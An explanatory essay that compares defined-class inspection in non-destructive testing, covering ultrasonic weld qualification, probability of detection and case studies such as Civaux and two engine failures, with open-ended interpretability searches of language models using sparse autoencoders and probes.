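# Inspecting for defined flaws and searching neural networks for unknown ones

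## Two questions an inspection can answer

Inspectors use non-destructive testing (NDT) to look for damage in aircraft engines, pipework, reactor vessels and other equipment whose failure would be expensive or deadly. The methods leave the inspected part usable, and include ultrasound, X-rays, eddy currents and dyes that seep into surface cracks. Interpretability is a younger field, in which researchers study a neural network by examining the numbers it computes internally. Some researchers hope to learn this way whether a network is safe to use.

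Take one case from each. A technician moves an ultrasonic transducer along a weld in a reactor's pipework, looking for fatigue cracks, which are cracks that grow under repeated loading. She finds none above the size in her instructions and passes the weld. Elsewhere a developer hands a trained language model to a team of researchers and asks whether anything is wrong inside it. They study its internals for some weeks and find nothing that worries them. Both parties report a clean result, but each would like that result to support a different claim:

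- The weld contains no flaw of class X (here, fatigue cracks) above size a, with a stated confidence.
- The model contains no harmful flaw of any class.

The technician carried out a defined-class inspection, which looks for flaw classes chosen in advance, while the researchers carried out an open search, which is meant to reveal problems of a kind nobody has specified.

If an object has no harmful flaw of any class, then it has no large flaw of a particular class, provided that large flaws of that class are harmful. The converse does not hold. Suppose inspectors list n classes of flaw, inspect for each, and get n clean results. To conclude that the object is sound, they also need to know that every harmful class is on the list, and none of the n results is evidence of that.

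### The weld

An ultrasonic transducer uses the piezoelectric effect to convert electrical energy into mechanical vibration, which travels into the metal as ultrasound. Cracks and other irregularities change and scatter the waves, and an inspector can use the altered waves to judge the condition of the metal through its whole thickness. This makes ultrasound the dominant technique for crack-like flaws, according to *European Methodology for Inspection Qualification* (2010), an overview from ENIQ, the European nuclear operators' inspection network.

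ASTM's *Standard Terminology for Nondestructive Examinations* (2024) defines an indication as the response or evidence that an examination produces, such as a signal on a technician's screen. The technician then has to interpret it. An indication is false if something other than an imperfection caused it, nonrelevant if its cause is not grounds for rejection, and relevant if it needs evaluation. A flaw is an imperfection that nondestructive testing may be able to detect, and it need not be serious. It becomes a defect only when its size, shape, position or other properties fail the acceptance criteria, so a technician can call a flaw a defect only if someone has already written down what would be unacceptable.

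A flaw class is a kind of flaw defined precisely enough that people can tell what counts as an example and make examples for testing. ENIQ's sample data sheet for weld flaws that grow by fatigue from a manufacturing defect describes them as straight or perhaps bent, unbranched, tilted by up to 20 degrees and skewed by up to 5, with faces at least 25 micrometres apart and a roughness of 3 to 20 micrometres. A workshop can build a flaw like this into a test block. The rules for qualifying an inspection procedure and the measurement of how often inspectors find the flaw both start from such descriptions.

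That measurement is the probability of detection (POD). The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), a handbook for aerospace and vehicle inspection, defines POD at size a as the fraction of existing targets of that size that an inspection should find. A hit is a detection where there is a flaw, a miss is a failure to detect a flaw, and a false call is a reported detection where there is no flaw.

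POD rises with flaw size. For reactor welds, Meyer and Holmes (2022), in *Guidance for Performing Probability of Detection Analysis for Nuclear Power Component Inspections*, express size as the depth of the flaw divided by the thickness of the wall, t, which runs from 0 to 1. Teams examine test blocks containing flaws of known depth, and analysts fit the recorded hits and misses with an S-shaped curve:

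POD(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₁ − β₂t))

They choose the β₁ and β₂ that make the recorded hits and misses most probable. The curve for an ideal inspection would be a step instead of an S, because the inspection would miss every flaw shallower than some depth and detect every deeper one.

The curve applies only to the class of flaw in the blocks. In each of the three weld studies that Meyer and Holmes compare, POD was higher for cracks running around the pipe than for cracks running along it, because the sound has to travel mostly or wholly through weld metal to reach a lengthwise crack. They also warn that stress corrosion cracks have complicated shapes that mechanical fatigue cracks do not simulate. A good score on fatigue cracks is therefore not enough to show that an inspection will detect stress corrosion cracks well, even in the same weld with the same equipment.

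The technician's claim includes a "stated confidence" because the number of trials is finite. The fitted curve gives a best estimate of the flaw size at which POD reaches 90 percent, but about half the time that estimate will be too small. Inspectors therefore often quote a larger size, written a90/95, chosen by a method whose result would exceed the true value in 95 percent of similar experiments. NASA has a simpler method for a single target size, which requires 29 flawed specimens. An inspector whose true POD was exactly 90 percent would find all 29 flaws with probability 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7 percent, so if she finds them all, a POD of 90 percent or lower is hard to believe.

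In damage-tolerance analysis, the method behind AFGROW's *NDI Capability Evaluation for Cracks*, engineers base their calculations on the largest crack the inspection might have missed. The smallest crack it can find matters much less. Used this way, an inspection that finds no cracks sets an upper limit on one kind of damage.

### What a clean result is worth

Probability of detection (POD) is the probability that an inspection finds a flaw that is present. Whoever signs off the weld wants to know how likely it is that a weld that passed is sound. The Department of Defense handbook illustrates the difference with an example of 10,000 parts, 30 of them defective. It compares an inspection that detects 90 percent of defects and passes 90 percent of sound parts with a coin toss.

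| | Defective, detected | Defective, passed | Sound, false call | Sound, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent inspection | 27 | 3 | 997 | 8,973 |
| Coin toss | 15 | 15 | 4,985 | 4,985 |

With the better inspection, fewer than 3 percent of the parts that gave an indication are defective, because false calls on sound parts far outnumber the hits. Of the parts that passed, 99.97 percent are sound, but the figure for the coin toss is 99.7 percent. Most of the reassurance from a pass comes from defects being rare and would be there without any inspection.

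The inspection's own contribution is easiest to see in odds. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a flaw after a clean result = odds before × (1 − POD) / (1 − PFP)

where PFP is the probability of a false call. For the better inspection the multiplier is 0.1/0.9, so a clean result cuts the odds of a defect to a ninth. For the coin toss it is 0.5/0.5, and the result changes nothing.

The formula also applies to damage that nobody had in mind. If that damage doesn't change the ultrasonic signal, an indication is equally likely with and without it, so the multiplier is 1 and the technician's clean result is no more informative than the coin toss. The result may be better evidence than that, since ultrasound responds to many sorts of discontinuity. But nobody has made the test pieces needed to measure POD for this damage, and nobody knows how common it is, so both numbers on the right-hand side are unknown.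 The clean result may still be some evidence of general soundness, but we can't say how much.

Even for the named class of flaw, an inspection provides limited evidence. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* compares a 90 percent probability of detection (POD) with the requirement for commercial aircraft, a catastrophic failure probability of one in a billion per flight hour. At that POD, a single inspection can reduce the probability of failure by only about a factor of ten.

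The Department of Defense handbook describes the purpose of a production inspection as finding an "unknown defect", a phrase that could mislead here. Inspectors don't know whether a particular part has the defect, or where, but they do know what kind of defect they are looking for, because other people have already measured how well the inspection finds that kind in specimens.

### Activations, features and superposition

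A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector x of D numbers for each token. These numbers are called activations, and each is the output of one neuron. Researchers mostly cannot interpret the vector by reading its entries one by one, because neurons in language models tend to be polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron encodes many concepts (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026, *Position*).

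The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that the model represents concepts as features and has more features than neurons. Features are patterns in the activations, usually directions in the D-dimensional space. If there are more of them than neurons, the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, and each neuron contributes to several features.

A model with two neurons and three concepts shows how this can work. Suppose the concepts are rabbits, the Byzantine Empire and meningitis, and their directions are spread evenly around a circle: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A token about Byzantium, at strength 2, gives activations of about (−1, 1.73). Someone looking only at the first neuron sees −1 and can't tell whether the token is about Byzantium or meningitis, because a meningitis token at the same strength would give the same value. Someone who knows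 the three directions can identify the concept by measuring how far the activations point along each, which gives 2 for Byzantium and −1 for the other two.

This method depends on few concepts being active at once. If all three are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and both neurons read zero. This tends not to be a problem in real text, because a large body of text covers a huge range of concepts but any one sentence involves very few of them.

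### The sparse autoencoder

In the example the directions were given. In a real model nobody knows them, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way to learn them from data. It is a small network that takes in the activations x, converts them into a longer list z that is mostly zeros, and rebuilds an approximation x̂ from that list. Training minimises

L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total size of the entries in z, and a larger λ pushes more of them to zero. The list z has M entries, and M can exceed D, so the dictionary can contain more features than there are neurons.

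Suppose an SAE with three entries has learned the three directions above, and the Byzantium token has activations (−1, 1.73). The encoder multiplies these activations by a matrix whose rows are the learned directions, which gives scores of −1, 2 and −1. It then replaces negative scores with zero, leaving z = (0, 2, 0). The decoder multiplies each entry of z by its direction and adds the results. Only the second entry is active, so the output is twice (−0.5, 0.87), or about (−1, 1.73), which matches the original activations of both neurons.

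In practice, the penalty makes the match slightly inexact. With λ at 0.2, the loss for this token is lowest when the active entry is 1.9, because lowering the entry by the last tenth reduces the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error. Some SAEs avoid this trade-off by dropping the penalty and keeping only the K largest scores. Whatever method enforces sparsity, full-sized dictionaries fail to reconstruct part of the activations, and this unexplained variance is one obstacle to calling any dictionary complete.

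The entries have no names after training, so researchers collect texts on which an entry is strongly active and texts on which it is weakly active, and ask another language model what the first group has in common. They can test the proposed description by having a model label new texts for the concept and comparing the labels with the entry's activity. Researchers have used this procedure to find entries for the Byzantine Empire, for two-digit numbers between 10 and 20, and for the dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia. An active entry is in some ways like an indication on the technician's screen, and somebody has to interpret it and decide whether it matters. The technician has acceptance criteria for that decision, but the researcher has none, and an entry for bleach and ammonia could as easily belong to a model that warns people as to one that harms them. Enumerative safety, the proposal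 to show that a model is safe by listing all its features and checking that none is dangerous, would require that judgement for every entry.

### Named concepts and unnamed damage

Much interpretability work is defined-class inspection. The standard tool is the probe, a classifier trained on activations to detect one concept the researcher has named. The researcher collects texts with and without the concept, records the model's activations on each, and fits a weighted sum of the activations, often passed through the S-shaped function that analysts use for POD. The researcher then measures the probe's hit rate and false-call rate on texts held back from training.

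SAEs have done rather badly at this job. Peng and colleagues describe an evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE entries did not outperform classifiers trained directly on the activations. This is not very surprising, since a reconstruction cannot contain more information about a token than the original did. In a second evaluation by Wu and colleagues, four simpler methods beat the SAE at detecting 500 concepts.

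Peng and colleagues argue that these results don't apply to the more interesting use of SAEs, which is discovery. In a detection task the researcher supplies the concept, but an SAE used for discovery can reveal concepts that the researcher would not have thought to test. In one of their examples, researchers studied the human preference ratings that developers use to train chatbots. They looked for SAE features that predicted which responses people preferred and found, among other things, that raters often preferred toxic responses.

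This is a real advantage, but the search in that example was only partly open. The researchers did not know which concepts they would find, but they knew what the concepts had to predict. The team with the language model has no such target. Once a concept is found, anyone can label the data for it directly and see whether the pattern holds, and Peng and colleagues rightly count this as protection against unreliable features. However, it protects only against false calls, since a miss produces no concept to check.

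Engineers sometimes inspect without specifying the damage they are looking for. The French code for reactor inspection, as ENIQ summarises it, has a "conventional" category for areas where neither the design nor operating experience gives any reason to suspect a flaw, but where safety may still require an inspection. Because there is no specified flaw to build into a test block, the code sets the recording threshold by reference to a hole 2 millimetres across, drilled into the side of a block. An inspector who finds nothing can report that no signal in the volume she scanned reached that threshold. She has stated the sensitivity of her equipment, but she would need to know more about the damage to work out what she would have detected at that sensitivity.

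## How specifying the flaw makes an inspection testable

The inspector needs a description of the damage to work out what she would have detected. European nuclear operators write one before an important inspection goes through qualification, in which independent experts assess whether the procedure, its equipment and the people using it can find the described flaws.

The American code for reactor inspection, ASME Section XI, used to prescribe how inspectors should carry out an ultrasonic examination. *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains why this changed. Experiments between 1971 and 1978 showed that ultrasonic procedures were less reliable than experts believed, and inspectors in the field missed large cracks that were already leaking, for example at the Nine Mile Point plant. More detailed instructions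 would not have solved the problem, because nobody could write down precisely how to tell the echo of a crack from an echo caused by the shape of the weld or the structure of its metal. A new approach, added to the code in 1989, requires inspection teams to demonstrate their performance on specimens containing flaws.

A test like that needs flaws, so someone has to choose them. In Europe, most operators follow ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026). Engineers start with the damage they expect and the flaws it would produce. They work out what signal those flaws would return, write a procedure to detect it, try the procedure on test pieces, and then make a claim about what it can find.

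### From expected damage to a list of flaws

When the load on a stainless steel pipe keeps changing, engineers expect fatigue cracks, and specialists in metallurgy and fracture work out how large the cracks could become and where they would lie. Their work might lead to a claim like the example in ENIQ's *Strategy and Recommended Contents for Technical Justifications* (2010), that the inspection procedure will reliably find fatigue cracks that run around the pipe, are more than 5 millimetres high and 15 millimetres long, and tilt by no more than 5 degrees from the through-wall direction. The claim covers austenitic stainless steel pipes 100 to 200 millimetres in diameter, with walls 20 to 60 millimetres thick.

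Before qualification starts, the ENIQ methodology requires the following information, most of it from the plant operator:

- the objectives of the qualification;
- a full description of the component, including anything that affects the inspection, such as its surface finish or restricted access;
- the types, dimensions, orientations, locations and morphologies (the detailed shapes) of the flaws;
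- any criteria for accepting or rejecting a flaw once an inspector has found it;
- the performance required in detecting, locating, sizing and characterising flaws;
- the qualification level, for operators who grade how much assurance they need.

The example covers most of the third item, but "reliably" is too vague for the fifth. The parties have to agree on a detection rate and, if false calls matter, on what rate of false calls is unacceptable. If they replace "reliably" with "at least 90 percent of the time", a trial could show the sentence to be false.

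The qualification body, as ENIQ calls the panel of experts, does not check whether the operator has listed the right flaws. It receives the metallurgists' conclusions, but how they reached them is outside the scope of qualification. Sixteen jurisdictions described their practice for ENIQ's *Study on Maintenance of Inspection Qualifications pending Changes of Input Data* (2024). According to the summary of their answers, the body makes sure that the specification includes the necessary information but is not accountable for its content. A certificate therefore covers only the inspection's ability to find the listed flaws. The operator's engineers may have excellent reasons for their list, but a successful qualification is not further evidence that the list is right.

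### From flaws to a signal and a procedure

Engineers can predict a flaw's echo once they have specified its shape and orientation. A crack that runs straight into the wall from the inner surface forms a right-angled corner with that surface. Sound entering the corner bounces twice and goes back the way it came, to the probe on the outside of the pipe. If the crack tilts by 5 degrees, the returning sound is 10 degrees off course. With a 45-degree beam and a flat wall 60 millimetres thick, the centre of the echo reaches the outer surface 18 or 26 millimetres from the probe, depending on which way the crack leans. The beam spreads as it travels, so the probe still picks up a weaker echo. For larger tilts, a designer might instead rely on the faint waves that scatter from the tip of the crack, which depend less on the crack's angle.

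That calculation needed the tilt of the crack, its position and the thickness of the wall. ENIQ uses the term influential parameters for everything about the flaw, component or equipment that might affect the result, and essential parameters for those that affect it significantly. Possible essential parameters for the equipment include the beam angle and the signal level at which an inspector has to record an indication. Each essential parameter has a range, and the qualification holds only within those ranges.

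Suppose the operator wants to use the example procedure on a wall 70 millimetres thick. It may well work, but the sound has further to travel and returns weaker, and the evidence only covers walls up to 60 millimetres. The operator would need to extend that evidence before relying on the result. New equipment can also require more evidence. If the first qualification tested a single set-up, changing the set-up invalidates it. If the engineers instead worked out the range of settings over which the inspection succeeds, they may only need to show that the new equipment stays within that range.

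Whether a procedure's certificate remains valid therefore depends more on what has changed than on the certificate's age. In 12 of the 16 jurisdictions that answered ENIQ, the certificate never expires as long as nothing changes, while the other four set a fixed term or review date. If some of the supporting information changes, eight of the 16 prohibit further use of the certificate, and the other eight may allow it after a review.

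The procedure must also specify how the inspector reaches a verdict from the signals. ENIQ considers a procedure unsuitable for qualification if it does not fully describe its decision steps, because the result could depend too much on the expert applying it. An open search of a language model would have difficulty meeting this requirement, because the researchers decide during the search what should worry them.

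Even good instructions leave something to the inspector's judgement, so inspectors may have to qualify as well. A general certificate shows that an inspector has broad knowledge of a method such as ultrasound. ENIQ distinguishes this from its own, more stringent process, which requires the inspector and the system together to meet a specific detection target in a particular situation.

### Test pieces and the number 29

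A workshop then makes pieces of pipe containing the specified cracks. According to ENIQ's *Qualification Levels and Approaches* (2025), test pieces for the highest qualification level are likely to be replicas of the real component, with flaws as realistic as possible. At lower levels, flat plates with machined notches and flat-bottomed holes may be enough, particularly if engineers can explain how the results relate to the real component.

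In an open trial, the team knows what the test piece contains and has to justify its results in detail. In a blind trial, the team does not know where the flaws are or how big they are, but it does know what kind of flaw the procedure is for, so the trial is still a defined-class inspection.

NASA's figure of 29 cracks is the minimum that can support a POD of 90 percent with 95 percent confidence, and the team has to find all of them. A team with a true POD of 90 percent would pass only 4.7 percent of the time. With 28 cracks, it would pass 5.2 percent of the time, just above the 5 percent that the confidence level permits. A trial that allows one miss needs 46 cracks. Good procedures will also often fail the 29-crack test. One with a true POD of 95 percent would find all 29 cracks only 23 percent of the time.

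Shepherd, Gandossi and Simola (2009) point out in *Link Between Risk-Informed In-Service Inspection and Inspection Qualification* that all this work gives one point on the POD curve. They name seven properties that affect whether ultrasound detects a flaw: depth, length, location, tilt, skew, shape and roughness. Testing three values of each would mean 2,187 combinations, and at 29 flaws per combination the workshop would have to make more than 63,000 flaws.

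Nobody builds test pieces with every possible combination of flaw properties. ENIQ's *Guidelines for the Design of Test Pieces and Conduct of Test Piece Trials* (2011) describes building only the combinations that are hardest to detect. If the procedure finds those flaws, it should find the easier ones too. Engineers support this with a technical justification, a written case that draws on physical reasoning, mathematical models, laboratory studies and experience from other plants. It has to show that the results on the test flaws also apply to the other flaws in the specification.

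The shortcut can make the test pieces unsuitable if the inspection method changes, because the hardest flaws for ultrasound may not be the hardest for X-rays. A team that practises on the hardest flaws may also tune its equipment to them and get worse at finding others. ENIQ therefore recommends including the more likely flaws as well. The approach also relies more heavily on expert judgement than a purely statistical trial would. According to Shepherd and colleagues, it usually produces a statement about whether there is high confidence in the inspection for a specified system, component and range of defects. The statement doesn't include a measured POD.

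A flaw can also be called the hardest only within a defined set of flaws. A fatigue crack tilted by 5 degrees may be the hardest in the example, but a branching stress corrosion crack could be harder.

By itself, a perfect score on 29 fatigue cracks is no evidence about the branching crack. If the POD for fatigue cracks is p, the probability of finding all 29 is p²⁹, whether the POD for stress corrosion cracks is 10 percent or 90 percent. Engineers might connect the two PODs through physics, for example by modelling how a branching crack scatters sound, but they would first have to describe the branching crack, which would make it part of the specification.

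### When nobody can specify the flaw

ENIQ distinguishes three situations according to how much engineers know about the damage.

In a specific defect situation, inspectors have already found a type of flaw in one component, and similar components could have it too. ENIQ's example is cracking in a reactor pressure vessel beneath the cladding, the layer of corrosion-resistant metal on the vessel's inner surface. Because the type of flaw is well known, the specification can describe it in detail.

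In a postulated defect situation, engineers have reason to suspect a type of flaw but do not know its exact characteristics. ENIQ's example is mechanical fatigue in pressure vessel components. Where possible, engineers fill in the missing details from experience with similar flaws in similar components. These details may be wrong, but they are specific enough for a workshop to build the flaw and for a trial to test the inspection procedure.

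In an unspecified defect situation, nobody has found or postulated a flaw, or identified a process that might cause one. The operator inspects as a precaution, or because an existing standard requires it. According to ENIQ, "no inspection qualification is possible" when the types and positions of defects cannot be specified.

If nobody has specified the flaw, the workshop has no drawing from which to make a test piece, and engineers cannot predict an echo because the calculation needs a shape and an orientation. They also cannot measure a detection rate, because they don't know what to count as a flaw and so don't know how many are present.

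A drilled hole like the one in the French code can stand in for the missing flaw, but then the claim is about holes.

A more promising way round the rule is to take pipes out of service, inspect them, and then cut them up to see what the inspection missed. This would give the total number of flaws needed to calculate a detection rate, without anyone naming the damage in advance. ENIQ allows field experience of this sort to become the most important part of a technical justification if there are enough similar components, though engineers often have to cut parts open to validate it. The detection rate would apply to the mixture of damage in those pipes, as far as the people cutting them up could recognise it. A type of damage that had not yet started in any of the pipes would not affect the rate.

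Operators still have a reason to carry out inspections they cannot qualify. ENIQ (2024) acknowledges that some risk of unexpected degradation always remains. Inspection provides an element of defence in depth, the practice of having several layers of protection in case one fails. Even an inspection with an unknown detection rate can find damage. That damage can then move into the specific category, as it did after inspectors found unexpected cracks at Civaux, a French nuclear power station, and engineers can build test pieces for it.

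Researchers who must determine whether anything is wrong inside a language model have no defined flaw to look for. They can define one flaw at a time by describing a fault they suspect and training a model to have it.

### Coverage of the weld and coverage of flaw classes

Inspectors often report what percentage of a weld they scanned. A weld around a pipe 150 millimetres in diameter is about 471 millimetres long. If a bracket prevents the inspector from scanning 47 millimetres of it, she has covered 90 percent. Both lengths come from a drawing or a tape measure, and engineers can check the coverage beforehand by running the scanner over a test piece with the component's full geometry.

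If a crack is equally likely anywhere along the weld, multiplying this percentage by the POD gives the share of cracks the inspection detects in the whole weld. An inspection that scans 90 percent of the weld and detects 90 percent of the cracks in that part detects 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, of all the cracks.

To turn this into a figure for all harmful flaws, the technician would need to know what share of them belong to the classes she can detect. She can count the classes in the specification, but nobody has a complete list to compare them with. Even with a complete list, the share of classes covered would depend on how finely someone divided the flaws. If the only classes were cracks and corrosion, an inspection for cracks would cover half of them. Splitting corrosion into pitting and general thinning would reduce coverage to one third, although neither the weld nor the inspection had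 changed.

Weighting each class by the harm it is likely to cause would avoid that problem, but it requires estimating the probability of kinds of damage that nobody has thought of. Statisticians can sometimes estimate what a search has missed from what it has found, if they make assumptions about the unseen part.

Researchers studying a language model can report something like the first kind of coverage, such as the share of its layers they examined or the number of texts on which they recorded activations. Even if they examined every layer, they could not tell from that how many kinds of problem their methods would have detected.

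The missing share matters in engineering because operators use inspection to reduce risk. Shepherd and colleagues define the percentage by which an inspection reduces risk as

R = (1 − P_with / P_without) × 100

where the two P's are the probabilities that the component fails with and without the inspection. They assume that the inspection targets a specific mechanism of degradation. Suppose that mechanism is fatigue, and that the inspection prevents 81 percent of the failures it would cause. If fatigue accounts for every failure, R is 81 percent. If it accounts for half of them, and the inspection does nothing about the other half, R is about 40 percent. The certificate and the scan record would be the same in both cases.

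## When the damage was not on the list

Inspectors looking for one kind of damage sometimes find another. In 2021, inspectors checking pipes at the Civaux nuclear power station for fatigue cracks found a different kind of crack that nobody had expected there. However, two aircraft engine parts from the same period passed their inspections and later burst in use.

### Civaux and the spurious indications

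EDF, the company that runs France's reactors, shuts each one down every ten years for a thorough inspection. At Civaux 1, the inspection included ultrasonic checks on the safety injection pipes, which carry borated water to the main cooling circuit if that circuit breaks. The inspectors were looking for thermal fatigue, which is cracking caused by repeated temperature changes, and they recorded signs of possible flaws near the welds of several pipe elbows.

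EDF extended the checks to neighbouring welds, cut out the affected pipes and sent the welds to a laboratory, according to *Detection of cracks in pipes of the emergency core cooling system* (2021), an information sheet from IRSN, the French institute for nuclear safety. Metallurgists there traced the cracks to stress corrosion, in which mechanical stress and a corrosive environment together damage the metal. If one of these pipes broke, operators could not stop the leak by closing a valve, because the elbows are between the reactor and the isolation valves. A second, independent set of pipes could still cool the core, but an earthquake, or cold water suddenly entering the hot pipes, might break several weakened pipes at once.

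Metallurgists already knew that stress corrosion could crack stainless steel. In French plants they had seen it in pipe between isolation valves, where the water chemistry can differ, but they did not expect it here. *Stress Corrosion Cracking in French Reactors* (Simon, 2024), a talk from the French nuclear regulator, describes the discovery as accidental.

The inspection revealed damage outside its specification, but this is only limited support for open search. According to ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2, Chooz B2* (2022), the regulator's notice about the cracks, the process for finding thermal fatigue is less effective on stress corrosion, and inspectors may have classed the resulting indications as spurious. Inspectors did class indications as spurious in earlier ten-yearly checks at Chooz B1 and B2, two reactors of the same design. EDF shut both reactors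 down to inspect them again, and the first results from Chooz B2 resembled those from Civaux. EDF also began rereading the old results from all its other reactors.

Rereading old inspection records can only find damage that left a recorded signal. Suppose a set of welds contains 100 stress corrosion cracks. Sixty return a signal strong enough to record, but inspectors dismiss 50 of those signals as echoes from the shape of the weld and report only 10 cracks. Someone who rereads the records with stress corrosion in mind could find up to 50 more. Finding the other 40 would take a better inspection, because their signals were too weak to record.

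EDF therefore changed its ultrasonic process as well. Inspectors found the first cracks with hand-held probes, but most of the later inspections used more advanced equipment. Simon reports that probes with many small transducers instead of one seem the most precise at detecting and sizing these cracks. A working group of western European regulators considers it good practice to qualify an inspection on real stress corrosion cracks rather than on notches or fatigue cracks.

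By February 2024, EDF had carried out 972 weld inspections and found 54 cracks more than 2 millimetres deep. The pipe walls are 20 to 25 millimetres thick, and according to Simon, a crack becomes critical at a depth of around 5 to 7 millimetres. Most of the cracks were less than 6 millimetres deep, but one at the Penly 1 reactor was 23 millimetres deep. All the stress corrosion cracks of 6 millimetres or more were in welds that the builders had repaired during construction.

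These figures amount to one crack for every 18 inspections, but they don't show how common such cracks are in French reactors, because EDF concentrated on the pipes it considered most at risk and a single weld can have more than one crack. They also don't give a POD, because nobody knows how many cracks the 972 inspections missed.

During the campaign, inspectors also found thermal fatigue cracks, up to 12 millimetres deep, in welds that engineers had not considered the most sensitive to thermal fatigue. Engineers had included this type of damage in the original inspection programme but were partly wrong about where to look for it.

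More recently, Nuclear Engineering International relayed a report in La Tribune that the regulator had found "hints" of stress corrosion at Civaux 2, in pipes that EDF had already repaired. The newspaper relied partly on an unnamed source, and it did not report confirmed cracks. If laboratory work confirms stress corrosion, replacing a cracked pipe would not be enough to end the problem. That would not be very surprising, since Simon describes the root cause as very difficult to understand and probably a combination of several factors.

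### Air France 66 and the undetectable grains

The ultrasound at Civaux did respond to the damage, but some damage starts from a feature that no non-destructive method can detect. Such a feature caused an engine's fan hub, the titanium forging that holds the fan blades, to break apart on 30 September 2017 as an Airbus A380 with 521 people on board climbed over Greenland. Large pieces of the engine fell away, and the crew landed safely in Canada.

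BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A380-861 equipped with Engine Alliance GP7270 engines* (2020), the French investigators' final report, attributes the failure to cold dwell fatigue. Titanium alloys can slowly deform under a steady load even at room temperature, and holding the load on a part during each flight can make fatigue cracks start much sooner. Engineers had known this since the early 1970s, when fan disks in other titanium alloys failed early. But scientists, manufacturers and certification authorities all thought that Ti-6-4, the alloy in this hub, was insensitive to the effect. It had a long service record without any such incident, and its composition put it in a group of alloys with little or no known sensitivity.

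The hub was approved for 15,000 flight cycles (one takeoff and landing each) but failed after 3,534. Fatigue leaves fine lines on a fracture surface, roughly one per flight. The manufacturer's laboratory counted about 1,650 of them, so the crack started after roughly 1,880 cycles. The manufacturer's model, which did not include cold dwell fatigue, had predicted that one hub in a thousand would have a crack at that spot by 38,500 cycles.

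The crack began 1.4 millimetres below the surface of a blade slot, in a macro-zone, which is a cluster of grains whose crystals point in similar directions. Macro-zones form when a manufacturer works a titanium ingot into a bar, and forging the bar then makes them smaller. They are inherent to this process, so BEA does not class them as defects, and no standard limits their size. This one was about ten times larger and more intense than average, and its grains were unfavourably oriented to the main stress. The ultrasonic echo from a macro-zone is too weak to distinguish from noise, so metallurgists can only identify one by cutting up the part, polishing the metal and mapping its grains with an electron beam.

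Inspectors had examined the metal with ultrasound during production and found no anomaly. Later laboratory work supported their result, because the hub's composition and properties met the manufacturer's requirements. That result was correct about everything in the specification, but it was no evidence about macro-zones, which the specification did not cover.

Another engine manufacturer had seen a worrying result in a component test in 2007. It studied the effect in Ti-6-4 and changed the load limits for its own parts in 2010, seven years before the accident. It did not formally tell the certification authorities or the international working groups, though BEA is not certain that telling them would have changed general practice.

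After the accident, inspectors had to examine the other hubs in service without knowing why this one had failed, because its fragments lay under the snow in Greenland. They began by looking for nicks, dents and scratches on the visible parts of the hubs, including the front face, where stresses are highest. They found damage on 19 hubs, and the manufacturer came to think maintenance tools had probably caused the failure. It calculated that a surface flaw 0.38 millimetres deep could break a hub in about 3,500 cycles, which fitted this explanation because the deepest damage inspectors reported was 0.36 millimetres.

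Searchers recovered a large fragment of the hub 21 months after the accident, and it showed no tool damage near the fracture. The scratches on the other hubs were worth repairing, but they had made the wrong explanation more convincing. Inspectors who look for one kind of damage can find it without learning anything about the failure they are investigating.

The manufacturer now requires eddy current and ultrasonic inspections of the hubs every 330 cycles to look for cracks instead of macro-zones. A crack that took 1,650 cycles to grow would be present for about five inspections, although it might be too small to detect at the first. By March 2020, inspectors had found no cracks in the other hubs.

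An earlier check for cracks might have prevented this hub's failure. By BEA's counts, the crack reached the surface after about 770 cycles of growth and had been open there for some 250 cycles when mechanics last inspected the hub, 622 cycles before it failed. The manufacturer introduced eddy current inspection of the slot bottoms only after the accident.

### American Airlines 383 and the quiet inclusion

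Metallurgists knew about the flaw in the next case, and they had a method that could have found the cracks growing from it. On 28 October 2016, a Boeing 767 was accelerating for takeoff in Chicago when a turbine disk in its right engine burst. A fragment went through the wing, cut a fuel line and opened the fuel tank. The leaking fuel caught fire, and 21 people were injured during the evacuation, one seriously.

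The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Uncontained Engine Failure and Subsequent Fire* (2018) traces the burst to a "discrete dirty white spot" in the disk's nickel alloy. This is a patch of unusually coarse grains with strings of microscopic oxide particles, and in this disk it was a few millimetres across. Metallurgists knew which step in the melting process produces such spots and that fatigue cracks tend to start in them. Before the disk was finished, one company inspected the metal bar with ultrasound and another inspected the forging made from it, but neither found anything.

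Ultrasound normally detects a dirty white spot because forging opens small cracks or voids around the oxide particles, and these reflect sound. This spot had no voids, and its density was close to the surrounding metal's. The NTSB concluded that the inspection methods used in production most likely could not have detected it. American aviation regulators had already described flaws like this in 2008 and called them "stealth" anomalies.

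The engine's manufacturer and the metal producer later studied six other dirty white spots from recent production. Five had voids or cracks, and the result for the sixth was inconclusive. This supports the explanation, but it can't show how many spots have no voids, because ultrasound had already detected all six. Engineers who used these six as test pieces would get a POD that was too high for dirty white spots in general, since the six came from the part of the class that was easy to find.

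Airline mechanics had another chance in January 2011, when they took the engine apart. They tested the disk with a penetrating dye, which shows only cracks that are open to the surface, and with eddy currents, which reached a depth of about 0.33 millimetres. The edge of the largest flaw was about 3.6 millimetres below the surface of the disk's central hole. The NTSB estimates that one crack growing towards that surface was then about 1.8 millimetres long. The disk passed and flew for another 3,057 cycles before it burst.

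By 2011 an ultrasonic inspection should have detected the cracks, even though the original spot had returned no recognisable echo. The NTSB recommended that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) require ultrasound or another subsurface method for the critical rotating parts of all engines in service. The FAA had already proposed such inspections for this family of engines. The NTSB also asked the FAA to lead a review of improved ultrasonic methods for inspecting nickel alloys during manufacture, although nobody knows whether these methods would have found the spot.

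The existing production inspections had worked fairly well overall. This was the only case in US commercial aviation in which a flaw from this melting process had cracked or broken a part made of the alloy. But inspections with a good record over many parts could still routinely miss one variety of a known flaw.

### What the list adds to a signal

A crack reflects sound whether or not a specification lists it. An inspector can locate the crack before knowing what it is, because the delay before the echo returns gives the distance to whatever reflected the sound.

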